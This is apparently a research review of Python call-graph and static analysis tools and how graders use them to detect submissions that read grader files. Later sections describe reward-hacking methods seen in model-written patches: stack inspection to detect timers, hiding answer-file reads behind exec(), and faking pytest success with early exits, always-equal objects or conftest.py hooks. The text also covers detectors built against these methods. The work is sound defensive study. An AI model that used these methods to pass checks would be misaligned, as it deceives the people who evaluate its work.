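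The stricter measure matters more for a grader, because a tool can report a path from a submission to a grader file only if it finds every call on the path. If a tool finds each call with 70 percent probability, independently of the others, it finds all the calls on a five-call path only about 17 percent of the time. Real programs don't follow this formula exactly, because several paths may lead to the same function and one missing call may break many paths.

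JARVIS handles some language features that PyCG ignores. In four small programs that use `with` statements, JARVIS found all 15 calls and PyCG found three. Results on small programs may not hold in real applications, though. JARVIS also found every call in 12 small programs that stored functions in dictionaries, but in the real applications, functions stored in lists, tuples and dictionaries were one of the two main causes of missing calls.

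### PoTo runs library calls during the analysis

If a program gets an object from a library that PyCG doesn't analyse, PyCG can't follow the object any further. PoTo can often continue because it runs some library calls in the real Python interpreter.

The rest of PoTo is a points-to analysis, which computes the set of objects that each variable may refer to. PoTo first breaks the program into simple statements such as `x = y`, `x = y.f` and `x = y(z)`. Each statement constrains these sets. For example, `x = y` requires the set for `x` to contain everything in the set for `y`. PoTo adds objects to the sets until all the constraints hold.

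This program, similar to an example by Rak-amnouykit and colleagues, uses Python's library for text patterns:

```python
import re

def number_pattern():
    return re.compile(r"\d+")

def check(text):
    match = number_pattern().match(text)
    return match.end()

check("42 apples")
```

PoTo analyses it roughly as follows:

1. The expression `re.compile(r"\d+")` contains only a library function and a constant, so PoTo runs it and gets a real pattern object.
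2. `number_pattern()` belongs to the program, so PoTo analyses it without running it and concludes that it returns this pattern object.
3. PoTo reads the attribute `match` from the pattern object and gets the library's real method.
4. The variable `text` may hold the string `"42 apples"`. PoTo now has a real method and a real argument, so it makes the call and gets a real match object.
5. PoTo can therefore resolve `match.end()` to a method of that object.

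In the original example, Pytype, a widely used type-inference tool, could infer only `Any` for the equivalent variables. PoTo would also fail at step 4 if `text` came from a user, because it would have no string to pass to the method.

PoTo successfully runs each statement at most twice, because otherwise it could keep creating new objects forever. Its published rules make no exception for calls with side effects, so by those rules it would also run a line such as `os.mkdir("reports")`, which uses only a library function and a constant. Anyone who uses this method on untrusted code should therefore isolate the analysis as they would isolate the program itself.

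Rak-amnouykit and colleagues describe PoTo as unsound by design. It has no specific rule for `with` statements, and it doesn't give nested functions access to the outer function's variables. It also treats `a[i]` as an ordinary list lookup even if the class of `a` defines its own lookup method.

In a comparison of PoTo and PyCG on ten packages, PyCG finished on only five. The following counts cover only the functions in those five packages that both tools reached but for which they reported different calls. PoTo reported 2,315 correct edges and one false edge. PyCG reported 1,711 correct edges and 951 false ones, nearly all of which led to functions that don't exist. The false edges were concentrated in two packages.

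These results leave out functions that PoTo didn't reach. PoTo started mainly from each package's tests, so a function may be missing from its graph only because no test leads to it. In `invoke`, a package for running tasks, PoTo's graph had 99 functions while PyCG's had 738. The researchers also had no list of all the real calls, so they couldn't calculate PoTo's recall. They concluded that missing edges were a more pressing problem than false ones for all the tools.

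Laursen, Xu and Møller (2024) developed a related method for JavaScript called approximate interpretation. It runs parts of the program to find out which property names it computes, and passes this information to a static analysis. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski note in *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) that recovering such names raises recall. A JavaScript tool that can't determine a computed module name sometimes misses the whole module. The method should also suit Python code that computes names from constants as it loads, such as a loop that registers a handler for each file format. PoTo already does part of this by evaluating expressions made up of constants and library calls.

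### Half of the calls in 39 projects

In *DyPyBench*, Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel (2024) compared PyCG's results with the calls that 50 popular open-source projects made while their tests ran. Each project comes from a different field, such as date handling, web crawling or robotics. Together they have almost 30,000 tests, which run 82 percent of the code. The researchers inserted code into each project to record which function called which. They left out calls that the tests made directly, because they were interested in calls within the projects.

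PyCG produced a call graph for 39 of the 50 projects. It took more than six hours on six of the others, needed more than 60 gigabytes of memory on three, and crashed on two. In the 39 projects, the tests produced 6,306 different edges, each linking a caller to a function it called. PyCG's graphs contained 49 percent of them.

In 92 percent of the missing edges, the called function didn't appear anywhere in PyCG's graph. Of these missing functions, 59 percent were methods of built-in types, such as a string's `strip()` method. Another 12 percent or so of the mismatches arose only because the two tools gave the same function different full names.

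If calls to built-in types account for a similar share of the missing edges, PyCG therefore finds more than half of the calls between a project's own functions. The published percentages don't give the exact figure, because the 59 percent counts each missing function once, however many edges lead to it.

Leaving out calls to methods of built-in types is often harmless, since a method like `strip()` doesn't call any code in the project. But in `rows.sort(key=price_of)`, the list's `sort()` method calls `price_of()` for every row, and a tool that ignores `sort()` may miss those calls. For a grader, a call to a file object's `write()` method could also be the most important edge in the graph.

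Test runs can't show how many of PyCG's edges are false. Its graphs for the 39 projects contained 60,565 edges, almost ten times as many as the tests produced, and many of the extra edges may be real calls that no test triggered.

Call-graph tools for Java seem to do better. According to Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, Sui and colleagues measured a median recall of 88 percent against executed calls in 31 Java programs. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tools and counted differently.

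### "Unreachable" functions that ran

A security scanner can use a call graph to discard reports about code that the program never reaches, so if the graph wrongly shows code as unreachable, the scanner can discard a report of a real flaw.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski checked how often such verdicts are wrong. Their tool, SourceLens, searches a program for risky code and then determines whether the program can reach the function that contains it. SourceLens gets its call graph from Joern, which represents a program as a graph that users can query. SourceLens traces calls from the top-level code of every file and from all functions named `main`. These starting points include the program's real one, and the extra ones can only increase the number of functions that SourceLens counts as reachable.

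The researchers then ran two command-line programs, Sublist3r and asciinema, which records terminal sessions. They counted a function as executed if at least one statement in its body ran.

| | asciinema | Sublist3r |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the program | 134 | 98 |
| Unreachable, according to Joern's graph | 123 | 24 |
| Executed, although supposedly unreachable | 113 | 19 |

More of the verdicts may be wrong, because a function that didn't run may still be reachable. For example, the researchers ran Sublist3r without a network connection, so its code for processing successful search results never ran.

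For asciinema, some of the test runs were written after the verdicts had been seen, and some of these targeted particular functions. The project's own test script, run unchanged, executed 86 of the 123 functions with negative verdicts, so even without the later runs, at least 86 of those verdicts (about 70 percent) were wrong.

The two programs are small and may not be typical. Salis and colleagues made call graphs by hand for five packages, and Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose these two because Joern's graph disagreed with the hand-made one. In the other three, either the two graphs agreed on every negative verdict, the hand-made graph reached almost no code, or both graphs lacked the script that starts the program. The study tested only Joern.

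The hand-made graphs also had gaps. In asciinema, 66 of the 123 functions were unreachable in both the hand-made graph and Joern's, but 57 of these ran. Many of the calls missing from the hand-made graph were property reads and `with` blocks, which Salis and colleagues may not have meant to count as calls. In Sublist3r, the hand-made graph lacked 21 of the 87 direct calls that the researchers observed. All 21 were calls through `self` to a method that a subclass had overridden. PyCG's recall of 70 percent was therefore measured against an incomplete list of calls.

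### Calls through values, `with` blocks and properties

Most of the calls that Joern missed were in quite ordinary code:

```python
class Recording:
    def __init__(self, path): ...
    def __enter__(self): ...
    def __exit__(self, *error): ...

    @property
    def duration(self): ...

def show(path):
    with Recording(path) as recording:
        print(recording.duration)
```

The body of `show()` contains only two call expressions, but it also runs `__enter__()` and `__exit__()` for the `with` block and `duration()` for the property. If `__enter__()` returns an object of another class, the tool has to look for `duration` in that class.

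To identify the missing edges, the researchers recorded the calls between each program's functions and looked for them in Joern's graph. Nearly all the missing ones fall into a few groups:

| How the program makes the call | asciinema | Sublist3r |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a method of an object held in an attribute, variable or parameter | 18 | 0 |
| Enters or leaves a `with` block | 16 | 0 |
| Reads a property | 13 | 0 |
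| Calls a class that it has passed around as a value | 7 | 11 |
| Creates an object, which runs `__init__()` | 7 | 2 |
| Resumes a generator | 7 | 0 |
| Passes through library code | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 73 | 17 |

All of these can occur in a program that never uses `eval()` or `getattr()`. Correctly resolving every string passed to such functions would not help with a `with` block or an ordinary property read, because there is no string to resolve.

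The researchers also wrote 27 small modules to test individual patterns. Joern missed at least one expected call in 17 of them, and a newer release did so in 18. In these tests, Joern generally linked a call such as `Recording()` to the class's `__init__()` method, but it often missed the link if the class name began with a lower-case letter. Python programmers usually capitalise class names, but the language doesn't require it.

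Some of the errors might have come from how SourceLens queried Joern's graph, which also contains references to methods that aren't linked as calls. When the researchers followed these references too, they reached only ten more of the 123 functions in asciinema and no more in Sublist3r.

Adding support for just one kind of call may not help much. When the researchers added only the missing calls through values to asciinema's graph, 46 of the 113 executed functions were still unreachable. When they added only the calls without a call expression, such as property reads, 103 were still unreachable. Adding both kinds left 12 unreachable. About a third of the functions became reachable only after the researchers added several kinds of edges, because the paths to them contained more than one kind of missing call.

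### Four missing edges and 50 functions

Joern's graph of asciinema lacked 73 observed edges, but a few of these did most of the damage. The program handles its commands with Python's `argparse` library, in a common style:

```python
record_parser.set_defaults(cmd=RecordCommand)
play_parser.set_defaults(cmd=PlayCommand)

args = parser.parse_args()
command = args.cmd(args)
command.execute()
```

When the user types `record`, `argparse` stores the class `RecordCommand` in `args.cmd`. The program then creates an object of this class and calls its `execute()` method. A tool can follow this call only if it accounts for the fact that `set_defaults(cmd=...)` can set `args.cmd`. Otherwise, its call graph has no edge from the start of the program to either command, and everything that only the commands use appears unreachable.

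To find the most important edges, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski added missing edges to the graph one at a time, always choosing the one that made the most executed functions reachable. The first three connected the program to its recording and playback commands and made 27 functions reachable. The fourth, for the call `record(...)`, made another 23 reachable. In that call, `record` is a parameter declared as `record=pty.record`, so its default value is a function in another module. These four edges accounted for 50 of the 113 functions. Reaching all 113 took 50 edges, and most of the later ones added only one function each.

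In Sublist3r, `main()` puts the search-engine classes in a list and creates an object from each. One edge from `main()` to one of these classes made 11 of the 19 functions reachable.

Recall counts every call edge equally, so it doesn't distinguish missing edges near a program's entry point from those at the ends of call paths. A tool could find 95 percent of a program's calls and still report most of the program as unreachable if the missing calls are near the entry point.

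The same problem can affect a submission. Suppose `solution.py` in the example repository keeps several data sources in a list of classes, and one of them opens `tests/expected.json`. A tool that can't track classes stored in a list may find the `open()` call but report no path to it from `total()`.

### Answering "unknown" instead of "unreachable"

SourceLens has a rule that changes some negative verdicts to "unknown", so that it doesn't hide the report. The rule applies if any of these conditions holds:

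- The function's name begins with an underscore. This includes special methods such as `__init__`.
- The target is a class and none of its methods are reachable, or its name contains a word such as `plugin` or `adapter`, which suggests that a framework uses it.
- The graph has no edges to or from the function.
- The function's file has few edges compared with its number of functions.
- The whole graph has almost no edges.

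The rule corrected 62 of the 113 errors in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r by changing the verdict on those executed functions to "unknown". Without its first condition, it would have caught only 14 functions in asciinema and none in Sublist3r.

The rule failed in the cases that mattered most for security. SourceLens had found risky code in six places in the two programs and judged five of them, all in asciinema, to be unreachable. One was in `pty.record`, the function behind the fourth edge, where SourceLens had flagged a possible way to inject system commands. All five functions ran in the researchers' tests, but SourceLens still judged them unreachable after the rule was applied.

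These functions have ordinary names, and the graph contains other edges around them. The missing edge is several calls further up, at the command dispatch, but the rule mostly checks the function itself and its file. The rule also left 12 executed property methods in asciinema labelled "unreachable" because their names don't begin with an underscore.

The study can't show how well the rule distinguishes wrong verdicts from correct ones. A rule that always returned "unknown" would correct every error but would be useless as a filter. Testing for this would have required many functions that really are unreachable. Among the functions with negative verdicts, only ten in asciinema and five in Sublist3r didn't run, and even those may be reachable. The rule changed the verdicts for three of the ten and two of the five.

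The rule also doesn't work for libraries. Since other programs may call any public function in a library, SourceLens can treat all public functions as starting points. Only functions whose names begin with an underscore can then be unreachable, and the rule changes the verdict for all of those to "unknown". In one set of library graphs, it changed all 5,322 negative verdicts. Much the same applies to a submission if the tests can import and call any of its functions.

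Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski mention over-approximation as another option, for example linking `command.execute()` to every `execute()` method in the program. This would reach the code behind the command dispatch, but they did not measure how much precision it would lose.

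## Why a sound analysis of full Python is impractical

Linking `command.execute()` to every method named `execute()` brings a tool closer to soundness, because the tool then reports several possible edges instead of none. To be sound for all of Python, it would have to add edges to every possible target of each call, string or replaced function it can't resolve. It would then report too many false edges to be useful. This is a greater difficulty in Python than the limit set by computability theory, which applies to every general-purpose language.

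### No tool can always give the right answer

Suppose a tool could always correctly answer the question "does this program ever import the grader?" It would then have to answer it for this program:

```python
n = 3
while sum(d for d in range(1, n) if n % d == 0) != n:
    n += 2
import tests.test_total
```

The loop searches for an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Mathematicians don't know whether one exists. If one does, the loop ends and the program imports the test file. Otherwise the loop runs forever. A tool that correctly determined whether the program imports the file would therefore settle an open question in mathematics.

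The same trick works with other programs in place of the loop:

1. Take any program that uses only whole numbers, assignments and loops, so that it can't import anything itself.
2. Add a line at the end that imports the grader.
3. Ask the tool whether the combined program ever imports the grader. The answer is yes exactly when the original program stops.

The tool would thus solve the halting problem, which is to determine for any given program whether it ever stops. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can do this for all programs, and this remains true for programs as simple as those in step 1, so the tool can't exist.

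However, a sound tool is allowed to report an import that never happens. A tool that reports every import statement it sees, whether or not the program reaches it, handles the example above without any number theory. The halting problem only rules out a tool that is sound and never reports a false edge.

The proof also works for C or Java if a function call replaces the import, yet sound tools exist for large parts of both languages. Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné (2020), in *Value and Allocation Sensitivity in Static Python Analyses*, write that Astrée, a C analyser, covers every possible behaviour of programs that don't load code dynamically, call functions recursively or use `longjmp`, which jumps out of several functions at once. Undecidability therefore doesn't explain why Python is harder to analyse than C. Gu, Yan and Yao (2026), in *PyFlow*, attribute the difficulty to a combination of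 language features, including functions stored as values, code that changes other code, and the way Python looks up attributes.

### How one unresolved line adds thousands of edges

Suppose a project has 2,000 functions and 500 calls through module names, such as `time.time()`. Each pair of a call and a function it may run counts as one edge.

Suppose the project contains the call `handler(rows)`, and the tool can't determine what `handler` holds. To be sound, it has to add an edge to each of the project's 2,000 functions. If it can determine that the function's name begins with `export_`, it only has to add edges to the 12 functions with such names. Even if it knows nothing about the name, it can use the number of arguments. If only 700 of the functions accept a single argument, it can rule out the other 1,300.

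A line such as `setattr(module, name, value)` can redirect calls elsewhere in the project. If the tool knows neither the module nor the name, any of the 500 calls may run the new value. With three possible values, that adds up to 1,500 edges. The count depends on what else the tool knows:

| What the tool knows | Calls that may change | Added edges |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even the possible values | 500 | up to 1,000,000 |
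| Three possible values | 500 | up to 1,500 |
| Three possible values, and the module is `time` | 30 | up to 90 |
| Three possible values, and the attribute is `time.time` | 20 | up to 60 |
| One possible value, and the attribute is `time.time` | 20 | up to 20 |

An unresolved `exec()` is worse, because its string can contain any code. If a function `apply_rule()` contains one, the tool has to report `apply_rule()` and every function that can reach it through other calls, say 600 in total, as possible readers of the grader files. The string may also replace functions in other modules, so any of the 500 calls through module names may later run code from the string. The functions that contain these calls, and all their callers, then become possible readers too.

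If the tool can show that the string is always `item.` followed by a single identifier, the executed code can only read an attribute. None of the 600 functions can then read a grader file through this `exec()`, unless the attribute is a property whose code opens one.

The effects also compound. Suppose 1,400 functions can reach the call `handler(rows)`. Because `apply_rule()` is one of the call's 2,000 possible targets, the tool must treat all 1,400 functions as possible readers of the grader files, even if `handler` never refers to `apply_rule()`. The tool must also assume that `rows` may be passed to any of the 2,000 functions, which can add possible targets to the calls inside them.

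Developers often prefer to leave edges out because a sound analysis can lose much more precision than it gains in recall. Suppose a tool correctly finds 6,000 edges in a project's ordinary code, and the project also has ten unknown calls and ten unresolved `setattr()` lines. If each unknown call has three real targets and each `setattr()` creates 20 real edges, the tool is missing 230 real edges. A sound tool may have to add 35,000 edges to include them, which lowers its precision from 100 percent to 15 percent. A tool that ignores the 20 lines keeps its precision at 100 percent and still has 96 percent recall.

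Java developers face the same choice when a program loads a class by a name that the tool doesn't know. In lecture slides, Smaragdakis, who studies program analysis at the University of Athens, rejects the option of returning every possible class because it is too imprecise.

An analysis tool may be unable to list every program that a string of code could contain, because a loop can build infinitely many of them. According to *Improving Dynamic Code Analysis by Code Abstraction* (2021), tools usually respond by stopping the analysis or forbidding `eval`. The paper's method instead represents all the possible programs as a single graph, which the tool can analyse.

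*SEA* (2017) had earlier presented what it calls the first proof of concept for a sound analysis of this kind in a script-like language. The researchers designed the language for the purpose, and it had no procedure calls or objects, which Python programs largely consist of.

### A soundness proof that didn't cover getattr

The *NoCFG* tool missed about a tenth of the recorded calls despite its soundness proof, because it didn't support reflection. The method drops conditions and loops, reducing a program to assignments, calls and return statements, and goes through these repeatedly until it finds nothing new. It collects a set of types for each variable, counting functions and classes as types. The proof shows that this set contains every type the variable can have when the program runs.

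The recordings from the five test projects contained 1,529 different calls, and the tool found 1,361 of them, or 89 percent. Recall ranged from 81 percent for `wifi` to 100 percent for `pytime`. Measured precision was about 90 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because many of the apparently false edges led to error handling that the tests never triggered.

The missing calls don't contradict the proof, because every attribute access in the paper's model of a program has a fixed name. The model has no equivalent of `getattr()` with a computed name. The paper's example of such a call is from Python's `ast` module, which processes a syntax tree by joining `visit_` to the name of a node's type, such as `If`, and looking up the method with the resulting name.

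*NoCFG* also explains how to add support for this. If the tool stored the text of each string as well as its type, it could work out that the call leads to `visit_If()`, `visit_Name()` or a general fallback method. The tested version does not include this support.

Smaragdakis (2016) points out that analyses sound for a restricted model of a language are typically not sound for the full language. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) adds that researchers usually write soundness proofs on paper, so the proof may contain a mistake and the tool may contain a bug. Even if both are correct, soundness depends on whether the model matches the language.

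### Sound analysis for part of Python

A group at Sorbonne University in Paris has spent years building a more complete model of Python. Their tool, Mopsa, uses abstract interpretation, a general method for deriving a sound analysis from a precise definition of what each statement does. Instead of actual values, the tool tracks descriptions that cover all the values a variable may have. Take this loop:

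```python
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
```

If every price is between 0 and 20, `total` is between 0 and 20 after one round and between 0 and 40 after two. The analysis could continue forever, so it eventually switches to a coarser description, "0 or more", which covers any number of rounds. Each step has to cover everything the real program could do, so the final description holds for every run.

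Mopsa looks for exceptions that a program raises but doesn't catch. To find them soundly, it has to determine which code each call, operator and attribute access can run. Building a call graph requires the same information.

Python has no formal specification, so Fromherz, Ouadjaout and Miné (2018), in *Static Value Analysis of Python Programs by Abstract Interpretation*, had to write their own from the reference manual and the behaviour of the standard interpreter. Their definition of `+` alone takes about 20 lines because, as with `==`, Python may call a method of either operand, and an exception can interrupt the process at any point.

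The tool's first version rejected programs that used `eval()` or `compile()`, or that imported modules from locations it could not determine in advance. It also didn't support recursive functions. It kept a list of each string's possible values or, when it couldn't, assumed the string could have any value.

*Static Type Analysis by Abstract Interpretation of Python Programs* (Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné, 2020) extended the work to programs that check types at run time. In the paper's example, a function returns its argument unchanged if the argument is a string. Otherwise, it uses `hasattr()` to check whether the argument has a method called `fspath`, and calls the method if it has one. The tool follows these checks and finds that the function can either return a string or raise an exception.

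The group's publications from 2020 and 2021 describe the following support:

| Feature | Support in Mopsa |
|---|---|
| Type checks with `isinstance()` and `hasattr()` | Yes |
| Redefined operators | Yes |
| Attributes added or removed at run time | Yes |
| Attributes with computed names | Yes, by considering every possible name |
| `super` and metaclasses (classes that create classes) | Not in 2020, but supported by 2021 |
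| Recursive functions | No |
| `eval()` | No |
| Finalizers, which run when Python discards an object | No |

The 2021 entries come from *Static Type and Value Analysis by Abstract Interpretation of Python Programs* (Monat, 2021), a lecture on the tool. The fourth row involves the same loss of precision as the `setattr()` example, because the tool stays sound by allowing for every name.

Precision also depends on whether the tool tracks values or only types. A type analysis can establish that the argument of `import_module()` is a string, but not which string, so it can't narrow down the import. In the group's tests, tracking values as well took about three times as long and used three times as much memory. It didn't rule out any possible type errors, though it removed many false warnings about list positions. For a dependence analysis, knowing the possible strings could well be worth the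 extra time.

The group has analysed only small programs. For one set of tests, Monat and colleagues chose 12 of the 44 benchmark programs that come with the standard interpreter, because they needed no external packages and few standard library modules. They also analysed PathPicker, a command-line utility of about 3,000 lines. In *Design of the MOPSA Abstract Interpreter*, Miné calls the tool an academic implementation that is not industrial-scale.

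Libraries are another obstacle. For much of the standard library, Mopsa relies on type annotations written by other people instead of analysing the code. An annotation gives the types of a function's arguments and result, but not the exceptions the function may raise or the files it may open. If an annotation is wrong or leaves something out, the analysis can miss real behaviour.

Many packages also contain compiled C code. Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné found C code in one in five of the 200 most downloaded Python libraries on GitHub (*A Multilanguage Static Analysis of Python Programs with Native C Extensions*, 2021). They extended Mopsa to analyse the Python and C code together, and it handled libraries of up to 5,800 lines within five minutes. They acknowledge that nobody has formally proved that their model matches the real interpreter.

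When Mopsa finds a feature it doesn't support, it reports an "unsoundness alarm". If a program triggers no such alarm, the model is meant to cover it completely, so a tool built on Mopsa could give much more reliable negative verdicts for it. Those verdicts would still depend on the model and the library annotations being right.

### Soundiness

Most developers of analysis tools aim for something less strict than soundness. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Communications of the ACM, 2015), a manifesto by Benjamin Livshits and nine other researchers, including Smaragdakis, argues that they should be open about this. Livshits and his colleagues knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that didn't make some unsound choices on purpose.

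A "soundy" analysis over-approximates most of the language but deliberately leaves out some behaviour of a few features that experts know to be difficult. For example, it may treat `eval` as doing nothing unless it can determine the string being evaluated. *NoCFG* uses "sound" in this weaker sense and refers to soundiness in a footnote.

The manifesto accepts that a tool could in principle model every feature soundly, but argues that in practice this usually destroys precision. The loss of precision often makes the tool too slow as well, because it has to compute and store enormous results.

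Ignoring reflection in Java can hide much of a program from the analysis, and few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` entirely. According to the manifesto, researchers should therefore state exactly what their tools ignore and measure the effect on real programs, for instance by comparing the results with recorded runs. *NoCFG* and *DyPyBench* both report such comparisons for Python.

Some Python analysis tools have documented gaps. *A Library for Representing Python Programs as Graphs for Machine Learning* (2022) warns that its analysis can miss the effects of stack-frame inspection, `eval`, `exec` and redefined operators, even in a simple addition. Salis and colleagues state that PyCG ignores code generated with `eval`.

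### When the author can benefit from the gaps

The manifesto includes security analyses among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness. This is reasonable for a company that scans its own code for accidental flaws. Its developers don't choose where to make mistakes based on what the scanner can detect, and an attacker may control the program's input but usually didn't write the program. A tool that finds 90 percent of ordinary calls will therefore probably help find many of the flaws.

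When code is graded, its author may benefit if the analysis misses a dependence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions read the expected answers, 45 with a plain `open()` call and five through a string passed to `exec()`. A soundy tool that ignores `exec()` catches the first 45, a recall of 90 percent. But if training penalises those 45 and rewards the other five, later submissions that read the answers may all use `exec()`, which would reduce recall to zero even though the tool has not changed.

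Publishing a list of ignored features doesn't prevent this. Graders can use the list to see which verdicts to doubt, but submitters can use it to see what the tool will miss. In his slides, Smaragdakis suggests measuring how much a tool misses and reducing this to nearly zero by learning how programmers typically use dynamic features. This has the same weakness, because someone who wants to avoid detection can use those features in unusual ways.

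A later article in Communications of the ACM is stricter, arguing that missed errors do more damage than false alarms. But it accepts soundiness for features that tools can't handle yet, such as reflection. This exception covers many of the dependences that a grader most needs to check.

Soundiness suits grading better if the tool reports every ignored feature it finds in a submission, as Mopsa does with its alarms. The grader can then treat a submission with an alarm as "unknown" and rely on negative verdicts only for the rest. Similarly, *JSAI* (2014), a sound analyser for JavaScript, doesn't support `eval` but warns the user whenever a program might call it.

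This works only if the alarms are sound. In both JavaScript and Python, `eval` is an ordinary function that a program can store in a variable and call under another name. A tool can find such a call by tracking the possible values of each variable, but would miss it by looking only for the word `eval` followed by a bracket. A Python tool would also need alarms for frame inspection and for any function replacement it can't resolve.

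The more often legitimate programs trigger an alarm, the less practical this approach is. None of the 28 real programs used to test *JSAI* called `eval`, so its policy triggered no alarms there. Python submissions would probably trigger more. Monat and colleagues say that Python programs rarely use recursion, but it is a natural way to solve many programming exercises, such as searching a tree or a maze. Without a hand-written model of dataclasses, every dataclass would trigger an alarm too.

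If 200 of 1,000 honest submissions triggered an alarm, someone would have to check them by hand or in some other way. The grader could instead reject them automatically, but this would amount to requiring everyone to write in a restricted subset of Python.

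## Checks that flag dynamic constructs in the syntax tree

A grader can detect that a submission contains a dynamic construct even when it can't determine what the construct does. If a patch adds a call to `sys._getframe(1)`, a sound analysis would have to link the new code to the variables of every possible caller. A syntax check reports only the added call and its line number, so it doesn't need a call graph or a list of the strings that a dynamic call might receive.

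A flag also doesn't show that the call ever runs or that it reaches anything in the grader. The check is still good enough for some tasks, because legitimate solutions hardly ever need the flagged construct. Ma and colleagues built such a check for their benchmark after finding patches that made a library faster only when they detected the timer.

### From a diff to a list of findings

The checker takes a diff, a text format for changes to files in which added lines begin with `+` and removed lines with `-`. Suppose an agent has to speed up a shop's reporting library, and its patch includes this change to a logging function:

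```diff
--- a/shop/report.py
+++ b/shop/report.py
@@ -1,4 +1,6 @@
 import csv
+import inspect as ins
 
 def log(message):
-    print(message)
+    line = ins.currentframe().f_back.f_lineno
+    print(line, message)
```

The new version also prints the line number that each message came from, which is a reasonable thing for a log to do.

The checker first records which lines are new, here lines 2, 5 and 6 of `shop/report.py`. It also notes which files the patch creates.

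The checker then ignores any new file that no other file in the patch imports. Coding agents often write small scripts to reproduce a problem or time a function, and leave them in the repository. These scripts may inspect the stack for debugging, but they don't affect the library. To find them, the checker builds an import graph of the files in the patch. For a new file `shop/tools/trace.py`, it looks for imports of `trace`, `tools.trace` or `shop.tools.trace`.

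Next, the checker parses the whole edited version of each remaining file, because the meaning of a new line can depend on an import elsewhere in the file. In the example, the file imports `inspect` as `ins`, so the checker treats `ins.currentframe()` as `inspect.currentframe()`. It also resolves functions that a file imports under another name.

The checker compares each call with a list of 17 functions:

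| Purpose | Functions on the list |
|---|---|
| Get one or more frames | `sys._getframe`, `inspect.currentframe`, `inspect.trace`, `inspect.stack`, `inspect.getinnerframes`, `inspect.getouterframes` |
| Go through the stack or turn it into text | `traceback.walk_stack`, `traceback.print_stack`, `traceback.format_stack`, `traceback.extract_stack` |
| Look up a frame's details or source code | `inspect.getsourcefile`, `inspect.getsource`, `inspect.getframeinfo` |
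| Register a function that Python calls with a frame at certain events, such as the start of each function call | `sys.setprofile`, `sys.settrace` |
| Find objects in memory | `gc.get_objects`, `gc.get_referrers` |

The checker also looks for calls that load a module such as `inspect` through `__import__()` or `importlib.import_module()`.

Finally, the check looks for four attributes that lead to a frame: `f_back`, `tb_frame`, `gi_frame` and `ag_frame`. It reports them on any object, because working out the object's type would require the kind of analysis the check is meant to avoid. A class with its own `f_back` attribute would cause a false positive, but few programmers would choose that name.

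In the example, the checker finds the call to `currentframe()` and the attribute `f_back`, both on line 5. Suppose an older function on line 40 of the same file also reads `f_back`. The checker finds this too, but then discards every finding that isn't on a line the patch added. Many mature libraries inspect the stack for good reasons, and without this step, any patch to a file that already does so would fail the check.

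If any finding is left, the benchmark counts the patch as incorrect, just as if it had failed the library's tests. The logging change would therefore make the whole patch count as incorrect, even though the change is harmless.

A plain text search would be easier to write, but a search for `inspect.currentframe` would miss the call in the example because of the alias. A search for `currentframe` alone would find it, along with every comment and string that mentions the function.

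### Known cheats and expert patches

Ma and colleagues had already found that some model-written patches inspect the stack. They report that the checker rejects those patches and accepts all the expert patches in the benchmark.

The first result shows that the checker works as intended on known cases. It is weak evidence about recall, because the researchers had already seen these patches and knew which functions to look for.

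The second result is more informative. The checker accepted all 498 expert patches in the benchmark, and a checker that wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of such patches would have only about a 5 percent chance of doing so. The false-positive rate for such patches is therefore probably below 0.6 percent. It may be higher for honest patches written by agents, which can contain leftover debugging code that maintainers would have removed before accepting a change.

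It isn't clear how the checker accepts the one expert patch that used frames, a speedup of pandas' `find_stack_level()`. A copy of the function on Gemfury, a package hosting site, starts with `inspect.currentframe()` and follows `f_back` until it reaches a file outside pandas. A comment in the code links to a Stack Overflow question about `inspect.stack()` being slow. If the expert patch added these lines, the rules above would flag it. The paper mentions "pragma suppression", which normally means a comment that exempts a line from a check, but doesn't explain how it works or whether this patch relied on it. Such an exemption is safe only if only the grader can add it.

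### What the checker takes for granted

The checker uses a fixed list of functions, so it misses any that nobody thought to include. It also checks only calls that appear in the patch itself. A patch that adds a warning with `stacklevel=2` correctly passes, because the code that inspects the stack is in Python's own library.

The same applies to helper functions already in the repository. Ma and colleagues deliberately allow patches to reuse existing stack inspection. This is sensible for a function like `find_stack_level()`, but old code may not stay harmless when new code calls it for a different purpose.

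The checker also relies on module names appearing literally in the source code. It can resolve `importlib.import_module("inspect")`, but not the same call with a computed name. If it flagged every dynamic import it couldn't resolve, it would reject ordinary plugin loaders such as `load_exporter()`.

The step that sets new files aside also relies on visible imports, so a grader using this method should always check files such as `conftest.py`, which take effect even though nothing imports them.

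Stack inspection suits this kind of check because it is rare in the code that the benchmark's tasks require. A list that included `getattr()` or `open()` would flag many ordinary patches, and one that included `exec()` would also flag legitimate code generators. Syntax-tree checks are not useful for enforcing the benchmark's rules against caching, because caches are a normal way to speed up a program. Ma and colleagues instead run each timing in a new process, so that a patch cannot look faster by reusing a result stored during an earlier run.

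### Confirming that the flagged code changed the grade

Rejecting a patch because of one line may be acceptable in a benchmark whose designers state what it measures. This rule is less suitable for counting how often models cheat, because the flagged line may have had no effect. Hu and colleagues, who studied how cheating spreads between coding agents, therefore combined a static detector with two evaluations of the same submission.

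Their detector looks for three known ways to make pytest falsely report success: ending the test process early with a success code, returning an object that compares equal to everything, and adding a `conftest.py` whose hooks change the reported results. The ordinary evaluator runs pytest and is vulnerable to all three. The strict evaluator blocks them by comparing results as text in a separate process without pytest. A process that ends early fails because it returns no result, a custom `==` method has no effect, and nothing loads `conftest.py`.

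For a submission *s* with test cases *C*, the rule is

```
confirmed(s, C)  =  detector(s) finds at least one method
                    and ordinary(s, C) = pass
                    and strict(s, C) = fail
```

The combinations of results show why all three conditions are necessary:

| Detector | Ordinary | Strict | Likely explanation | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a method | Pass | Fail | The method produced the pass | Yes |
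| Finds a method | Pass | Pass | The solution is correct without it | No |
| Finds a method | Fail | Fail | The code didn't run or didn't work | No |
| Finds nothing | Pass | Fail | An unknown method, or an error by the strict evaluator | No |
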